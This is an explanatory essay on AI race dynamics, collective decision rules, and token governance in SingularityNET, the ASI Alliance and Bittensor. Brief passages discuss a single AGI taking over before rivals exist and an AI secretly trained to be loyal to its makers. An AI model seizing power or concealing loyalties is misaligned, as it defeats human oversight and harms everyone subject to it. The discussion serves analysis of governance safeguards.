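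The old result about information has held up less well. It comes from the 2013 model, in which teams choose their level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and firms can hold back out of self-interest alone. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival responds. So it is safest for teams to know little about each other when they cannot react to one another, but firms that can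 react need to see what their rivals are doing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike, so fear of it gives no player a reason to let another win. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm that slows down makes the catastrophe less likely or merely lets another firm cause it.

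In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Decentralised projects mostly trail the frontier, so their developers may face the same temptation. But competition can also delay deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms sometimes wait to learn from their rivals' experience, although a race to the bottom becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

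### When any one actor can go ahead

Teams in a race cut corners because they want to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group can do harm even if all its members want only what is best for everyone.

Suppose that *N* companies each hold a model whose weights would be dangerous in public. Each company considers whether publishing would do more good than harm, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding that it would. If they judge independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Somebody therefore publishes with probability

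1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If *p* is 5 per cent, the probability is about 40 per cent for ten companies and 92 per cent for fifty. The most optimistic company decides for all the others, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but the rabbits he imported went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

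The curse is worst for actions whose harm is hard to judge. Bostrom and colleagues assume that people's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the truth. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the estimates, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of missing it, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about 50 per cent. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that at least one of ten actors misses it is only about 1 per cent.

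Thoughtful actors can protect themselves from the unilateralist's curse without talking to one another. An actor who is about to go ahead can treat the others' restraint as evidence against doing so. In a worked example, each of two actors should go ahead only if the benefit looks larger than about half a standard deviation, and each of four actors only if it looks larger than one standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also stresses that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. But this remedy requires each actor to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and to care more about making the right decision than about acting first.

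A more serious objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped them. A good average record is also less reassuring when one mistake could be impossible to undo, as with published weights.

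### When the majority decides

Adding voters can also improve a decision. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is right more often than any single voter. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

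When voters are usually wrong, the same arithmetic makes the majority wrong even more often. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. This could happen with a technical question on which most people share a mistaken intuition.

Voters also rarely judge independently, even when they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who share evidence or ways of thinking tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the evidence is misleading on one question in five, and each voter is right 40 per cent of the time on those questions and 65 per cent of the time on the rest. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 101 voters is now right only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding voters does not help. A thousand members of an AI network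 who all rely on one company's safety report have much the same problem.

Adding less competent members can also make a group's decisions worse. If one expert is right 90 per cent of the time and two colleagues are right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time. But people may not know in advance who the expert is, which is one argument for giving everyone a vote.

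Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen. Philosophers disagree about whether the question of how much risk people should accept for faster medical progress has a correct answer. If it doesn't, the case for a wide vote on it has to rest on fairness instead of accuracy.

### Ten actors under different rules

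Bostrom's pessimism about having many decision-makers and Condorcet's optimism are compatible, because they assume different rules for combining people's opinions. If any one actor may go ahead alone, whether an action is taken depends on the highest estimate of its value. Under majority rule it depends on the middle estimate, and if everyone has a veto, it depends on the lowest.

Suppose ten actors judge independently, and each is as likely to misjudge a harmful action as a good one. A majority means at least six.

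| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead (5% error) | Good action blocked (5% error) | Harmful action goes ahead (30% error) | Good action blocked (30% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 40% | under 0.001% | 97% | under 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | under 0.001% | 0.006% | 5% | 15% |
| Each has a veto | under 0.001% | 40% | under 0.001% | 97% |

A single decision-maker with a 5 per cent error rate would allow the harmful action 5 per cent of the time. With ten equally fallible actors, that action is eight times as likely if each can act alone, and thousands of times less likely if most of them must agree. Anyone who proposes to spread control over AI therefore has to specify both the decision rule and the number of participants.

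Letting any member veto a decision creates the opposite risk from letting any member act alone, because one member's mistake can block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. A veto is a sensible safeguard when a bad decision is irreversible and a good one can wait, but it is dangerous when inaction could do harm, for example when a network's members are deciding whether to shut down a system that has started to cause harm. A network could require broad agreement to launch a system and let a few members halt it. But if any one of ten members could halt it, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of a needless halt would be about 40 per cent.

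The table also assumes that the actors err independently. If all ten trust the same faulty test, they are all wrong at once 5 per cent of the time, and every rule fails at that rate. Shared errors therefore make free action safer than in the table and majority rule much less safe.

The result of a vote also depends on who can take part. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because it excludes people who could have gained that ability but chose not to, since they thought the action harmful. For example, someone who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds them, so a vote among the leading companies would leave out many of the people most worried about the risks. It would also leave out the millions of others whom the decision affects.

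Finally, a majority decision only works if the minority accepts it. If dissenters can fork the system, then in practice any one of them can act alone. Voluntary restraint sometimes holds. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But it had to hold for less than a year, whereas the labs in Gan's model would have to resist speeding up for more than five years.

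### One AGI project or several

The race models suggest that fewer developers would be safer, but they leave out the danger that a single developer, or its AI, could dominate everyone else. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, consider this danger the main reason for having many AGIs. They want AGIs with different owners and goals to restrain one another, much as the United States Constitution sets parts of the government against each other. This makes government slow, and they accept the same slowness in AI to avoid tyranny. They also think trying to give one AGI the perfect goal is hopeless, because philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what people should want.

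Bostrom's main worry is that one AGI might improve so suddenly that it takes over before others exist to check it. Peterson and colleagues answer that if its builders could control it well enough to give it good goals, they could also prevent a takeover and share the technology widely. But builders who could share a decisive lead may not be willing to, and in the race models they have strong reasons to keep it.

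A balance among AGIs also requires computers that they cannot break into. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system with a mathematical proof of its security. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, provided the hardware behaves as assumed. But they concede that the industry is very unlikely to widely adopt a security measure that adds even 3 per cent to costs. People would also need something to bargain with once AGI made their skills worth little, so they propose giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.

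Forethought, a research organisation, considers a more immediate version of the choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects a single project to reduce racing among Western companies. A single project might also give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause. But China might speed up in response, and stopping a project meant to beat China might be politically hard. A single project would be easier to protect from thieves, but they would have more reason to attack it.

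Forethought objects to a merger mainly because it concentrates power. Rival companies employ people with the skill and motive to expose each other's misconduct, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to its makers. They also compete to sell their best systems to the public. Designers could build similar checks into a single project, but the project might ignore them once it became powerful. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, and stresses how uncertain this is. Its alternative is several regulated companies, which is still very different from a network that nobody owns.

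Having several AI projects at the start may not be enough to prevent one from taking over. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government if AI then improves itself fast enough. Rivals can prevent that only by staying close behind the leader. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, a close rival makes the leader take less care over safety. Keeping rivals close to prevent a takeover can therefore make an accident more likely.

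A shared limit on speed could ease this conflict, because labs that slow down equally keep their relative positions. It would have to bind every lab, since each could gain by secretly speeding up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, contains no such limit. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it is voluntary and sets no penalties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily.

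Gan estimates that if such an accord only raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the labs would cancel part of the benefit by racing faster. If it also set a common pace, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. However, rival companies that agreed on a pace among themselves might breach competition law.

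## SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: rule by token holders

A vote protects people from one reckless actor only if the right people can take part and everyone accepts the result. SingularityNET and its partners have let their token holders vote on several large decisions, so their record gives some evidence on both points.

SingularityNET is a marketplace where developers publish AI services that process images, speech or text, and anyone can use them. CoinDesk describes the goal as a set of connected AI services that no single entity owns. SingularityNET's token, AGIX, served as payment and gave its holders a say in decisions. The project's white papers described a plan in which a foundation led by the founders would run the network at first, and token holders would take over more of the decisions as it matured. The token holders' biggest decision so far was to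 replace AGIX.

### The votes on record

In March 2024 SingularityNET agreed to merge its token with those of two other projects. Fetch.ai builds software that lets AI agents find and pay one another, while Ocean Protocol set out to spread the benefits of AI by making data easier to share and sell. The three projects formed the ASI Alliance and planned a common token, ASI, based on Fetch.ai's token, FET.

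Fetch.ai's members voted on the merger in three parts in April 2024. The results below come from Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), *ASI-02* (2024) and *ASI-03* (2024), which reproduce the votes recorded on Fetch.ai's blockchain.

| Proposal | Turnout | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn FET into ASI | 44.81% | 99.81% |
| Merge AGIX into ASI | 43.79% | 99.55% |
| Merge OCEAN, Ocean's token, into ASI | 43.74% | 99.75% |

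Only holders who had staked their FET could vote (FXStreet, 2024), and turnout here is a share of staked tokens, not of people. The totals do not show how much the largest wallets contributed, so the near-unanimity could reflect the views of thousands of people or of a few dozen.

Each proposal also needed a turnout of at least 40 per cent, and on Fetch.ai low turnout was a bigger threat to the merger than opposition. The figures imply that about 552 million FET could vote, and that the OCEAN proposal cleared the threshold by about 21 million. It would have failed if supporters with that many tokens, less than 4 per cent of the total, had not voted, but would still have passed with the same number of extra votes against it.

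SingularityNET's token holders also approved the merger, according to CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance*. Fetch.ai's announcement, *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), attributes the approval to votes by the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities and mentions no vote by Ocean's. Holders of OCEAN instead chose individually whether to exchange their tokens for FET at a fixed rate or keep them.

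The three Fetch.ai votes were on text proposals, which record a decision without making any software carry it out. According to FXStreet, the first proposal included a new name and new versions of the FET token contracts. Voters approved the plan almost unanimously, but the organisers carried out only part of it. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that nobody created a new contract. The existing token took the new name, although most exchanges still listed it as FET in October 2025.

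A later decision came closer to being binding. In September 2024 token holders voted on admitting CUDOS, a network that rents out computing power. The ASI Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* scheduled the vote for 19 to 24 September and the start of the token exchange for two days later. The alliance's *Token Migration Guide* records that the vote passed. In October, Fetch.ai asked its members to vote on a software upgrade that would move CUDOS onto its blockchain (*Finalizing the Integration of CUDOS into Fetch.ai's Mainnet and the ASI Alliance*, 2024). Because that vote was on specific software, it left the organisers less room to do something else afterwards.

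The alliance also proposed admitting PAAL, another AI token. That *ASI Governance Proposal* would have created about 160 million new FET, between 5 and 6 per cent of the enlarged supply, so existing holders had to judge whether admitting PAAL was worth holding a smaller share.

Members of Ocean's DAO, OceanDAO, voted on grants. According to Own Your Mind, an unsigned website that rates technology projects, OceanDAO ran 23 rounds of voting in 2021 and 2022, and the grants have since ended.

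These votes concerned names, exchange rates, new partners, upgrades and money. None limited what an AI service may do or set safety tests for it. In an interview with DL News, Goertzel named governance as one of two main ways to make AGI ethical and democratic, but token holders have yet to use it for that. They may also lack the authority to do so. In a profile of Fetch.ai, Blockworks found that people who stake FET can vote on the network's rules and upgrades, but it found no public evidence that they can direct the companies and foundations behind the network or withdraw money from its treasury.

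Token holders also have a financial interest in the result. In its announcement, Fetch.ai promoted the merger partly by pointing to a prospective combined value of 7.5 billion dollars and a place among the twenty largest cryptocurrencies. Investors reasonably care about this, but it gives little guidance on how to make AI good for people who own no tokens.

### Four ways to count votes

Most DAOs give each token one vote, as the imaginary translation network Ferry did, so those with the most money at risk have the most say. If one holder has 10,000 tokens and 100 others have 25 each, the large holder wins every vote, even if all the others vote together, because they have only 2,500 votes between them.

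Delegation lets people hand their votes to someone who has the time to study the proposals. On Fetch.ai, holders delegate their tokens to validators in return for a share of the rewards, and a validator votes with those tokens unless their owners vote themselves. Some of the turnout in April 2024 may therefore have come from people who never looked at the merger. They may also have chosen their validator for its reliability rather than its opinions, since they can lose part of their stake if it breaks the rules or goes offline for long. Delegation makes no difference to the example above, because there are still 2,500 votes whoever casts them.

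Delegation can also help an outsider take over a network. *Toward Web 4.0* lists Steem, a social media blockchain, among the networks known to have this risk. In 2020 the new owner of Steem's founding company voted out the network's elected operators with the help of several exchanges, which voted with their customers' tokens. Many users then forked the network and left.

Under reputation weighting, a member's votes depend partly on a record of useful work, which is harder to buy than tokens. If the large holder's tokens count at 20 per cent because of a poor record, and the small holders' tokens count at 90 per cent, the small holders win by 2,250 votes to 2,000. But somebody has to award the scores. If a committee does it, the committee becomes the real authority, and if members rate each other, friends can raise one another's scores. Goertzel's plan for reputation weighting on ASI:Chain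 would have to solve this problem.

Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on a proposal takes more tokens than the last. Casting *n* votes takes *n*² tokens, so a holder with 25 tokens can cast five votes and a holder with 10,000 can cast 100. One hundred holders with 25 tokens each can therefore outvote the holder with 10,000 by 500 votes to 100.

That result depends on knowing who everyone is. If the large holder divides the tokens equally among *k* false accounts, each account can cast √(10,000/*k*) votes, and together they can cast

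100√k.

| Rule | Large holder's votes | Small holders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Quadratic, one account | 100 | 500 |
| Quadratic, 25 false accounts | 500 | 500 |
| Quadratic, 400 false accounts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Quadratic, 10,000 false accounts | 10,000 | 500 |

With 25 accounts the large holder ties with the small holders, and with 400 it regains the four-to-one majority it had under the linear rule. With 10,000 accounts of one token each, its majority grows to twenty to one, so quadratic voting without identity checks can be worse for small holders than keeping the linear rule. They could split their own tokens too, but 100 ordinary members are less likely to go to that trouble than one investor with a program. Quadratic voting therefore brings back the Sybil attack that Ferry avoided by counting tokens.

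Identity checks would block invented people, but they would take away some privacy, and many blockchain users value anonymity. The checks would not stop the large holder from lending 400 tokens to each of 25 real friends who promise to vote as asked.

### Participation and concentration in DAOs

In *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) examined whether DAOs live up to their democratic promise. They identified problems including low participation, the concentration of tokens in a few hands, and a tendency for control to become centralised whatever the formal rules.

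These problems make each other worse. If 44 per cent of staked tokens take part in a vote, as in Fetch.ai's merger vote, holders of just over 22 per cent can decide it. Low participation can also undo a fairer voting rule. In the quadratic example, if only 20 of the 100 small holders vote, the large holder can match their combined votes without using false accounts.

Not voting can be reasonable for a small holder, who has almost no chance of changing the result but must still read the proposal and perhaps pay a fee. Balietti and colleagues explain that fees make voting on a blockchain expensive, so many DAOs hold their votes on ordinary websites such as Snapshot and record only the result on the blockchain. This is cheaper and easier to use, but the people running the DAO may ignore the result, and someone may be able to tamper with the website's database. A DAO that wants more people to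 vote may therefore have to trust its organisers more.

The proposed remedies have seen some use. According to Own Your Mind, OceanDAO used quadratic voting for its 23 rounds of grants, then replaced it with a system that gave weight to people who locked up their tokens. Ocean has ended that system as well. The 23 rounds show that a project can run quadratic voting. Finding out whether quadratic voting chooses better projects would require applying both rules to the same proposals and tracking what the winners did with the money.

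Ocean's example also shows that a DAO may count votes fairly on small grants while a few people hold the keys to most of its money, a problem that no counting rule can fix.

### The alliance breaks up

The merger combined the projects' tokens but left almost everything else separate. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, noted that each project would keep its own leaders, staff and treasury, with no fixed obligation to work with the others. A governing council would guide the alliance. Its proposed members were all founders: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy of Ocean. The alliance's legal entity was Superintelligence Alliance Ltd., a Singapore company, according to CryptoRank.

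Sharing a token while keeping separate treasuries was risky. A project that sold a large amount of FET would keep all the proceeds, but the fall in price would hurt every holder in the alliance. Each project could act alone, much like the companies in the unilateralist's curse, and also had a selfish reason to do so.

The dispute is over roughly 700 million OCEAN tokens, about half the original supply. In May 2023 Ocean put most of them in a multisig, a wallet that several key-holders must sign to use, and described them as meant "for community incentives". An April 2024 paper by the three founding projects gave the same purpose. The ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* cites both documents, along with Ocean's account of what happened next. In June 2025 OceanDAO moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new entity in the Cayman Islands with Pon as its sole director. On 1 July it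 converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET, at the fixed rate of 0.433226.

On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and left the alliance with immediate effect. The Block reported that Ocean wanted independent funding and control over its own token, whose supply it planned to reduce by buying back and destroying tokens. Forkast adds that Ocean blamed pressure from Fetch.ai. The alliance at first responded mildly, calling such transitions natural. A day later, Sheikh complained in a post that Ocean had given no warning. Bubblemaps (2025), a firm that traces tokens between wallets, collected this and other posts from both sides.

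According to Unchained, Bubblemaps found that nearly 270 million FET, worth about 120 million dollars, had gone to the exchange Binance or a private trading firm by 14 October. Sending tokens to an exchange is the usual first step in selling them, but it does not prove that they were sold. Ocean says that Ocean Expeditions raised much less, about 22.4 million dollars.

Each side accuses the other of breaking the deal. Fetch.ai says Ocean promised the tokens to the community and then sold them for its own benefit. Ocean calls this false and libellous. According to BeInCrypto, Ocean's main defence is that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement, so neither had any duty under it. Ocean also says Fetch.ai still owes 110.9 million FET to the contract that exchanges OCEAN for FET. At the fixed rate, that amount would cover about 256 million of the 270 million OCEAN that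 people had not yet exchanged.

In an open note, the alliance asked Ocean when OceanDAO had last made a decision by vote, who had chosen the key-holders, and whether the community had approved the conversion. These are good questions, although the alliance was a party to the dispute. They also apply to the alliance itself, whose members had proposed a council made up entirely of founders. Sheikh, the alliance's chairman, offered 250,000 dollars to anyone who could identify the people who signed for OceanDAO's wallet. Anybody could follow the tokens from wallet to wallet on the blockchain, but even Sheikh did not know who had decided to move them.

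### The lawsuit and government by code

On 24 October 2025 the news site Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return the tokens to settle the dispute. On 4 November, Fetch.ai and three token holders sued in a federal court in New York. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* describes their complaint, which names Ocean's foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO and three individuals, including Pon and McConaghy. It alleges fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract, among other wrongs. The plaintiffs say that Ocean sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of all FET in circulation at the time. They also want to represent other FET holders.

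A lawyer for Ocean's foundation said the suit seemed designed for social media and promised a vigorous response. Goertzel said that Ocean's recent actions had surprised him very unpleasantly, but that he would leave the legal questions to the lawyers.

In February 2026 the founders asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the court has no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over a decentralised organisation. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) lists the case, number 1:25-cv-09210, before Judge Dale E. Ho and shows no ruling on that request. No court has yet decided whether Ocean did anything wrong.

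The dispute is about promises, and nobody had to break the software to cause it. In Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token*, the foundation says that it gave up all control of the token contract in mid-2023. That contract governs the tokens in general, but the holders of the multisig keys controlled the spending of 700 million of them. They could convert those tokens without the community's agreement, because the tokens' stated purpose was written only in documents and the software did not enforce it.

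Ocean could have enforced the promise with a smart contract that held the tokens and released them only after a vote. According to CryptoSlate, the complaint alleges that Ocean had described something similar, telling people that software would distribute the tokens to contributors and that OceanDAO was fully autonomous. Such a contract would have stopped a small group from moving the money alone. It would also have slowed an honest change of plan, and a few large holders might still have voted the money to themselves.

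Unlike the blockchain, a court can decide what "for community incentives" meant, order people to reveal who held the keys, and make someone pay compensation for sales that nobody can reverse. CryptoSlate notes that American courts have already treated DAOs as associations of people when the courts could identify who controlled them. But a court needs authority over those people, and in this case even named founders with registered companies dispute that it has any. A network whose keys really were spread among hundreds of anonymous owners would be even harder to sue.

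Ordinary OCEAN holders had no vote on the 2024 merger and were instead offered the chance to exchange their tokens. Coin Bureau's *Ocean Protocol Review 2026* (2026) reports that the alliance has since suspended that exchange, and that Ocean's documents no longer give OCEAN any intended role in governance. The amount of AI activity involved is also small. By 24 September 2026, Ocean's new computing network had earned about 36,500 dollars since its launch in March, while the tokens in dispute were worth several thousand times that amount.

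## Bittensor: a market for AI work and its disputed control

Holders of SingularityNET's token voted on mergers and exchange rates. Holders of TAO, the Bittensor network's token, have no such vote, but where they put their money determines which AI projects get paid. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, Jacob Steeves, a former machine-learning engineer at Google, and Ala Shaabana, a computer scientist, founded the network in 2019. They copied Bitcoin's supply rules, so there can never be more than 21 million TAO, and the rate at which new ones appear halves every few years. Bittensor's software gives most new TAO to people who do AI work or judge it, whereas Bitcoin's gives new coins to people whose computers secure its shared record.

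### From a score to a payment

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work. A subnet's owner writes the rules for what the workers, called miners, must do and how validators should test them. Yellow's *Bittensor’s Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?* gives the examples of a subnet that pays miners to train general-purpose models and another that pays them to curate data. Validators stake TAO and score the miners, and other holders can delegate their TAO to validators.

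According to Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), the software gave 41 per cent of each subnet's new tokens to miners, 41 per cent to validators and their delegators, and 18 per cent to the owner. Bittensor's *Releases* states that since October 2026 owners have been able to change this split once a week, as long as miners get at least a third and the owner gets no more than a third.

An algorithm called Yuma consensus works out what each miner and validator earns. Unlike networks that pay for things software can measure, such as gigabytes of storage, Bittensor often pays for work whose quality is a matter of opinion, such as translation, so validators can inflate their friends' scores without obviously cheating. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how the algorithm counters this by cutting any score that exceeds a benchmark backed by half the stake.

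Suppose a translation subnet has three validators, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and two miners, Xan and Yara. Each validator divides 100 points between the miners. Ada and Ben score honestly, but Cleo has a secret stake in Yara's business.

| Validator | Share of stake | Points for Xan | Points for Yara | Xan, after the cut | Yara, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40% | 70 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
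| Ben | 35% | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Cleo | 25% | 10 | 90 | 10 | 40 |

A miner's benchmark is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. Only Ada, who has 40 per cent, gave Xan as much as 70. She and Ben together have 75 per cent and both gave him at least 60, so his benchmark is 60. Only Cleo gave Yara 90, but she and Ben together have 60 per cent and both gave Yara at least 40, so Yara's benchmark is 40. The software reduces any score above a miner's benchmark to that level and leaves the others unchanged.

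It then weights the remaining scores by stake:

Xan: 0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5

Yara: 0.40 × 30 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.25 × 40 = 36

Xan therefore gets 57 per cent of the miners' pay and Yara 43 per cent. Yara would have received 37.5 per cent if Cleo had scored the miners as Ben did, and 48.5 per cent without the cut. The cut removes about half of Yara's gain from Cleo's lie. The other half remains because Cleo gave Xan only 10 points, and the software lowers unfairly high scores but does not raise unfairly low ones.

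Cleo also loses income by lying. The software can reward validators according to how much of their scoring survives the cut. If it applies that penalty in full and ignores earlier rounds, each validator earns in proportion to stake multiplied by surviving points. Ada has 90 points left, Ben 100 and Cleo only 50, so Cleo gets 15 per cent of the validators' pay despite holding 25 per cent of the stake. In practice, each round typically counts for a tenth and the running average for the rest, so the penalty arrives gradually and a validator who spots a good new miner early keeps some of the benefit.

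This works only while honest validators hold most of the stake. Suppose Cleo has 55 per cent, Ada 25 and Ben 20, and everyone scores as before. Cleo alone sets both benchmarks, at 10 for Xan and 90 for Yara. Yara gets 87 per cent of the miners' pay and Cleo 73 per cent of the validators' pay, while Ada and Ben lose money because their honest scores differ from hers. Cleo's majority grows if she stakes what she earns.

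Bittensor acknowledges that it assumes an honest majority, but its simulations of a 512-member network show that a majority may not be enough. Honest validators with 60 per cent of the stake could keep their position if honest miners did at least 60 per cent of the useful work and validators largely agreed about quality. When opinions about quality varied widely, honest miners had to do 73 per cent. The protection is therefore weakest for work with no objective test, which needs it most because it depends most on validators' judgement.

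### Whatever scores well gets built

No manager tells Xan what to build, but the rewards influence the choice. If Ada and Ben reward fluent translations and rarely check their accuracy, Xan will earn more from a fluent model that invents facts than from an accurate one that reads badly. TAO Daily's *What’s left when the winner takes all?* describes some subnets that pay only the miner with the highest score, which strengthens this pressure. By writing the test, a subnet's owner can direct the work of strangers around the world without hiring them, but a bad test will direct that work just as effectively towards the wrong goal.

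Bittensor's subnets do a wide range of work. More than 70 subnet teams attended a conference in Montreal in September 2026, according to the press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (BrandingBuzz.Agency, 2026). One of them, Metanova Labs, announced that a laboratory was making and testing molecules that its drug-discovery subnet had produced. Others worked on robotics, rented out computing power or trained models, though on a small scale compared with the frontier companies.

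Until 13 February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received, through a body called the root network. An upgrade called Dynamic TAO then handed the decision to a market. Every subnet now has its own token, generally called alpha, and a pool that holds both alpha and TAO. People back a subnet by putting TAO into its pool and taking out alpha, which makes alpha scarcer in the pool and raises its price. The software treats that demand as a sign that the subnet deserves more of the new TAO.

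For example, suppose three subnets' tokens have average prices of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 TAO. If price alone determines how new TAO is divided, the subnets receive 50, 30 and 20 per cent of it. If investors then raise the third price to 0.07, the third subnet's share rises to 47 per cent and the others fall to 33 and 20 per cent, even if nobody's work has changed.

The market let far more people take part than the root network had, but it gives more influence to those with more money. It also rewards anything that raises demand for a token, useful or not. By April 2026 the software measured how much TAO flowed in and out of each subnet. *State of Bittensor*, by the cryptocurrency broker FalconX, describes how subnet owners adapted. Two of the largest subnets, Chutes and Lium, spent all or most of their revenue buying back their own tokens. Other owners cut miners' pay, because miners tend to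 sell the alpha they are paid, which counts as an outflow.

On 16 April, 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 per cent of the tokens meant for miners, and only 20 were destroying none. So the official payments could hardly have been steering miners' work in more than half of the subnets. FalconX asked how those miners were earning anything, and whether Bittensor had been overpaying for work.

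The developers have since changed the formula again. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), an official release note from July, explains that a subnet's share now depends on the average price of its token, with a penalty for destroying miners' pay. An upgrade later that month sharply reduced payments to subnets that fall below a minimum level of demand. These rules may remove some of the abuses that FalconX found, but an owner can still raise the token's price by buying it.

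### How concentrated the stake was

Stake determines the benchmarks in every subnet, so who holds it matters. Lui and Sun asked whether Bittensor was as decentralised as Bitcoin. They collected 6,664,830 daily wallet records from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets then active.

In the median subnet, the top 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. Their share ranged from 38 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and was below half in only three subnets. Rewards were more evenly spread: the top 1 per cent received a median of 24 per cent. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all wallets hold the same amount and 1 if a single wallet holds everything, averaged 0.98 for stake and 0.76 for rewards.

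Part of this inequality arises because most wallets belonged to miners, who mainly need computers, whereas validators need stake. But even among validators, the top 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. Stake per wallet is also a poor measure of what each person owns. One person can have many wallets, which would make true ownership more concentrated, while a validator's stake can include tokens delegated by thousands of others.

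In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together control 51 per cent of the stake. Concentration was lower in subnets that were older or had more participants, and it levelled off after about six months. But a few very large holders dominated even some subnets with more than 10,000 wallets.

A majority of a subnet's stake would let its holders set the scores, as Cleo did, and so take most of the pay. Lui and Sun compare such a majority to a "51 per cent attack" on Bitcoin, in which someone with most of the computing power rewrites the record. A majority stake would not let holders rewrite Bittensor's record, because only approved computers can add to its blockchain. Blockworks reports that the Rao Foundation, which develops the core software, runs those computers.

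Rewards also followed stake much more closely than performance. The table shows typical correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

The validators' figures are unsurprising, since Yuma consensus pays validators according to their stake. The miners' figures are more troubling, because a miner's own stake does not enter the formula. Lui and Sun take them as evidence that Bittensor rewards wealth over quality. But successful miners might also have more stake because they leave their earnings staked.

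The measure of performance is also weak. Lui and Sun used each miner's "trust" score, which Bittensor calculates as the share of the miner's stake-weighted score that remains after the cut. In the first version of the example, Xan's trust is 47.5 out of 51.5, or 0.92, and Yara's is 0.74. A bad miner that received 5 points from every validator would have a trust of 1, because nothing would be cut. A low correlation between trust and pay therefore does not prove that good work goes unrewarded, since it may reflect validators agreeing that some miners deserve low scores.

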